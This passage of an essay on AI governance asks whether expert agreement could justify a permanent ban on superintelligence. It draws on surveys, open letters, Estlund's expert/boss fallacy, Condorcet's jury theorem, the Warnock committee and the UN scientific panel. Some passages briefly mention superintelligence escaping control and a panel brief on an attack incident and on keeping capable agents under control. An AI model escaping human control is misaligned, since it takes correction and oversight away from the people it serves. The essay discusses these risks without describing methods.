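No large survey seems to have asked experts about a permanent ban. AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, including 9% who chose "much slower". In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, summarizes this as more than half favouring "slowing or stopping", which could suggest that many wanted a permanent halt.

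Experts broadly agree that the danger is too large to ignore and needs more research. They don't agree on when superintelligence will arrive or whether anyone can control it, and as far as anyone has measured, they don't agree on a ban either.

### Letters and signatures

Campaigners often cite open letters instead of surveys. Employees of the leading AI companies published one, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It first had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

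The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wanted to go further than the signatories but also understood them to be asking for preparations, not for a slowdown now. Amodei's desire for the world to be able to slow AI development is therefore weak evidence that he supports a permanent ban.

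Even a letter that did ask for a ban would not show what share of experts want one. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 AI researchers sign. The other 18,000 might disagree, but they might also have missed the letter, feared their employer's reaction or disliked one sentence. The share who support the ban could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If another 2,000 sign a letter against the ban, the upper limit only falls to 90%.

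People who choose to take part can also differ greatly from their field. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers gave 5% when asked almost the same question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as one likely reason for the gap, along with differences in timing and wording.

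Surveys have this problem too, though researchers at least know whom they invited. With a 10% response rate, even if half of the respondents see a serious risk, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions took the doomers' perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood her methods and underrate how robust they are. Figures as extreme as 5% or 95% are unlikely, because people who ignored the email would have to hold completely different views from those who answered it, but a survey like this can't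 establish a narrow majority.

It also matters who counts as an expert. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI's long-term impact to be good. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners did.

### From knowing better to being in charge

Suppose experts did agree. A supporter of a ban could then argue:

1. AI experts know better than other people whether superintelligence is too dangerous to build.
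2. Those who know better have the right to decide for everyone.
3. So AI experts have the right to ban superintelligence.

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. Anyone may reply to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule.

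Estlund doesn't mean that people should ignore experts. If a structural engineer tells a family that their house is about to collapse, they would be foolish to stay. But being correct about the danger doesn't give her the right to lock them out. A city inspector may do so only if a law gives him that power, and the council that passed the law could have given it to someone else.

He also considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He argues that even if education improves judgement, educated people may share other features that make it worse, and others can reasonably suspect this without being able to name those features. The same suspicion applies to AI researchers. Most are men, many are well paid, and many work for companies that want to build superintelligence. Some of those who warn against it have built careers on the warning. These facts don't prove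 that any of them is wrong, but they give outsiders a fair reason to refuse to let them decide.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade them off against each other, while experts and officials work out the means. He later added that experts should rule out proposals that depend on theories no competent expert accepts. Someone must also check that the experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose, and Christiano relies partly on people such as politicians and journalists who know enough about a field to question its specialists.

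Christiano leaves the ranking of aims to citizens and the choice of means to experts. A permanent ban is a means of surviving, but it also gives up some of the medicines, freedom and prosperity people want in exchange for more safety. Choosing it therefore requires ranking aims, which is a task for citizens under his scheme. Even on questions about means, AI researchers are only some of the experts required. Whether a government would obey a treaty, for instance, is a question for people who study governments.

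### A hundred and one judges

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is a mathematical argument for trusting a majority of experts. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, only one of which is right. If each member is right more than half of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

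If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. With 101 judges, the average number who are right is 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

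This result depends largely on the judges being independent, and experts in one field rarely are. Suppose the 101 judges trained on the same textbooks and rely on the same published evidence. In 70% of cases that evidence points the right way, and each judge is right with probability 75%. In the other 30% it points the wrong way, and each is right with probability only 25%. Each judge is still right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but the judges now tend to be wrong in the same cases.

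| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 70% |

When judges share the same evidence, adding more judges cannot raise the majority's chance of being right above 70%, because a large majority will be wrong whenever that evidence is misleading.

Experts can agree because they draw on the same sources, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case among language models. It put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models' answers probably reflect the same training data, which includes published surveys of experts, so their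 agreement may add almost nothing to those surveys. Human researchers are more independent, but they also read each other's papers and see the same estimates in the news.

Nobody knows whether the 60% is realistic, either. If experts were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent experts would be wrong about 98% of the time. Experts can't check their predictions about superintelligence the way weather forecasters check theirs every day, so nobody has a record of predicting what it does. The FRI scores its panel's AI forecasts as they come due, which may eventually show who is good at predicting the next few years, but it would be a leap to assume that those people can also predict extinction.

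The theorem also applies to ordinary voters. If 10,001 voters are each right only 51% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 98% of the time, the same as for the 101 experts. Voters' errors are surely not independent either, but someone who uses the theorem to give experts authority over the public needs a reason to think experts share fewer errors than voters do.

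### Questions that experts cannot settle

Condorcet assumed that the question being decided has a right answer. Parts of the decision on whether to ban superintelligence have right answers, at least in principle, but others depend on what people value.

| Question | Who has special knowledge |
|---|---|
| How likely is a superintelligence to escape control? | AI researchers |
| How many more diseases could it cure than narrower AI could? | AI and medical researchers |
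| Would laboratories evade a ban by moving abroad? | Experts on trade, intelligence and diplomacy |
| What risk of extinction is worth accepting for those cures? | Nobody |
| Is permanent disempowerment as bad as extinction? | Nobody |
| What should the law be while experts disagree? | Nobody |
| May people alive now close the question to later generations? | Nobody |

Philosophers have thought more about the last four questions than most people have, and their arguments can help voters. But philosophers disagree too, and a voter who rejects their conclusions hasn't made a technical mistake.

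Two AI researchers can therefore agree on every technical question and still disagree about a ban. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only 34% wanted slower development. If similar people answered both questions, at least one respondent in six saw at least a 10% risk and still did not prefer a slower pace. Some of them may think slowing down would not help, and others that the benefits are worth the risk. The woman with two years to live might also think the benefits are worth the risk, for reasons unrelated to computer science.

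Experts often estimate a risk and judge whether it is acceptable at the same time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the US national security professionals it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. Their estimate of the risk may deserve extra weight, but their tolerance for it deserves no more weight than anybody else's. Similarly, a researcher who calls a system safe has measured or guessed a risk and also decided that it is small enough.

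A permanent ban could also outlast the expert consensus behind it, even if today's experts were unanimous. The median estimate of the risk doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If it can double in a year, it could also fall substantially in twenty.

### Warnock and the 14-day limit

Experts advised on such a mixed question when Britain set its limit on embryo research, which Lord Hunt mentioned as a precedent in the House of Lords. The government set up the advisory committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist, Anne McLaren.

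McLaren could explain that the primitive streak, the first trace of the body, appears at around day 15, and that until about then the embryo can still split into twins. These facts gave the committee a reason to draw a line at day 14, but they could not show that an embryo deserves protection after that day and not before. Three members thought nobody should experiment on embryos at all, and published their dissent in the committee's 1984 report.

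Parliament took years to decide on embryo research and could have banned it. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. By April 1990, many MPs had heard from scientists, patients and churches, and the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

The committee could only advise. Its members did not have to agree, and because they had published their disagreement, MPs could see which parts of it were scientific and which were moral. Only Parliament could change the limit. By 2016 scientists could keep embryos alive for nearly two weeks, so the rule had begun to prevent research that was now possible. In 2024 the body that regulates such research recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days.

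A commission on superintelligence could work the same way, with AI researchers in the minority. However, the precedent covers only one country's decision about its own laboratories, and British voters could remove MPs who chose badly.

### Waiting for "broad societal consensus"

In December 2015, scientists from many countries met in Washington to discuss editing the genes of human embryos. The summit's organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create children with edited genes until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence has almost the same form, requiring both scientific consensus and public buy-in.

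Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who helped organize the summit, took the second condition more seriously than many scientists did. She argued, in a 2017 article and then in her book *Altered Inheritance* (2019), that the human genome belongs to everyone, so scientists should not decide alone whether to change it. She used "consensus" to mean a process in which people with different values look for a decision they can all accept, even if it isn't their first choice. She distinguished this from both unanimity and majority vote. In her view, the public should discuss whether to edit embryos before scientists discuss how.

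This explains what consensus is for, but not who may declare that it exists. The organizers of the first summit had named no body or procedure for doing so. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies proposed that trials could go ahead under strict conditions, which included public participation but not consensus. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The organizers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, condemned his experiment but said it was time to define a pathway towards responsible trials. They did not repeat the demand for broad societal consensus.

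In 2015 scientists set themselves a condition that had largely disappeared from their official statements within three years, although no public had agreed to anything. Baylis and others called for a moratorium in 2019, and in May 2025 three organizations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year one.

National law was more effective because legislatures and governments could set and enforce a rule, whereas a summit could only state what its organizers thought responsible. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

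Anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence to last until there is a consensus should say in advance who will judge whether that consensus exists, what test they will use, and who can overrule them. Otherwise the people most eager to proceed may decide that the condition no longer matters.

### What the UN's scientific panel could do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one candidate for judging the scientific part. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* says the panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027,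 according to the UN (2026).

The panel has already shown how experts can separate what they know from what they fear. In its September brief on the Hugging Face attack, summarized in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can keep more capable agents under control. Its members neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated their uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

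*UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026) reports that, according to co-chair Maria Ressa, the panel includes a finding only if there is broad scientific consensus for it. This makes its findings hard to dismiss, but the panel may have nothing to report on the questions that matter most for a ban. If 30 of the 40 members thought that people could build superintelligence safely and 10 did not, the panel would make no finding. A treaty that bans development until the panel finds superintelligence safe would then keep the ban in force, while a treaty that allows development until the panel finds superintelligence dangerous would let it continue. Governments choose between these defaults when they write the treaty, and they should not present that choice as the scientists' decision.

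Xinhua reports that the panel itself warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Research also cannot settle whether to act before then.

The panel would be more useful if it published the range of its members' views as well as what they agree on, with the reasons for each. It could also improve on existing surveys by using a list of experts that governments from every region had accepted beforehand and asking separate questions about timing, danger, safety and a ban. The next step could follow the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under the treaty, expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, and governments then decide whether to tighten the limits.

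The panel would face resistance even as an adviser. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American government that opposed the panel from the start would probably not lift or keep a ban on the panel's advice. The panel has not asked to make that decision either. When it released its preliminary report, António Guterres said that what to do with the science was "now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026).
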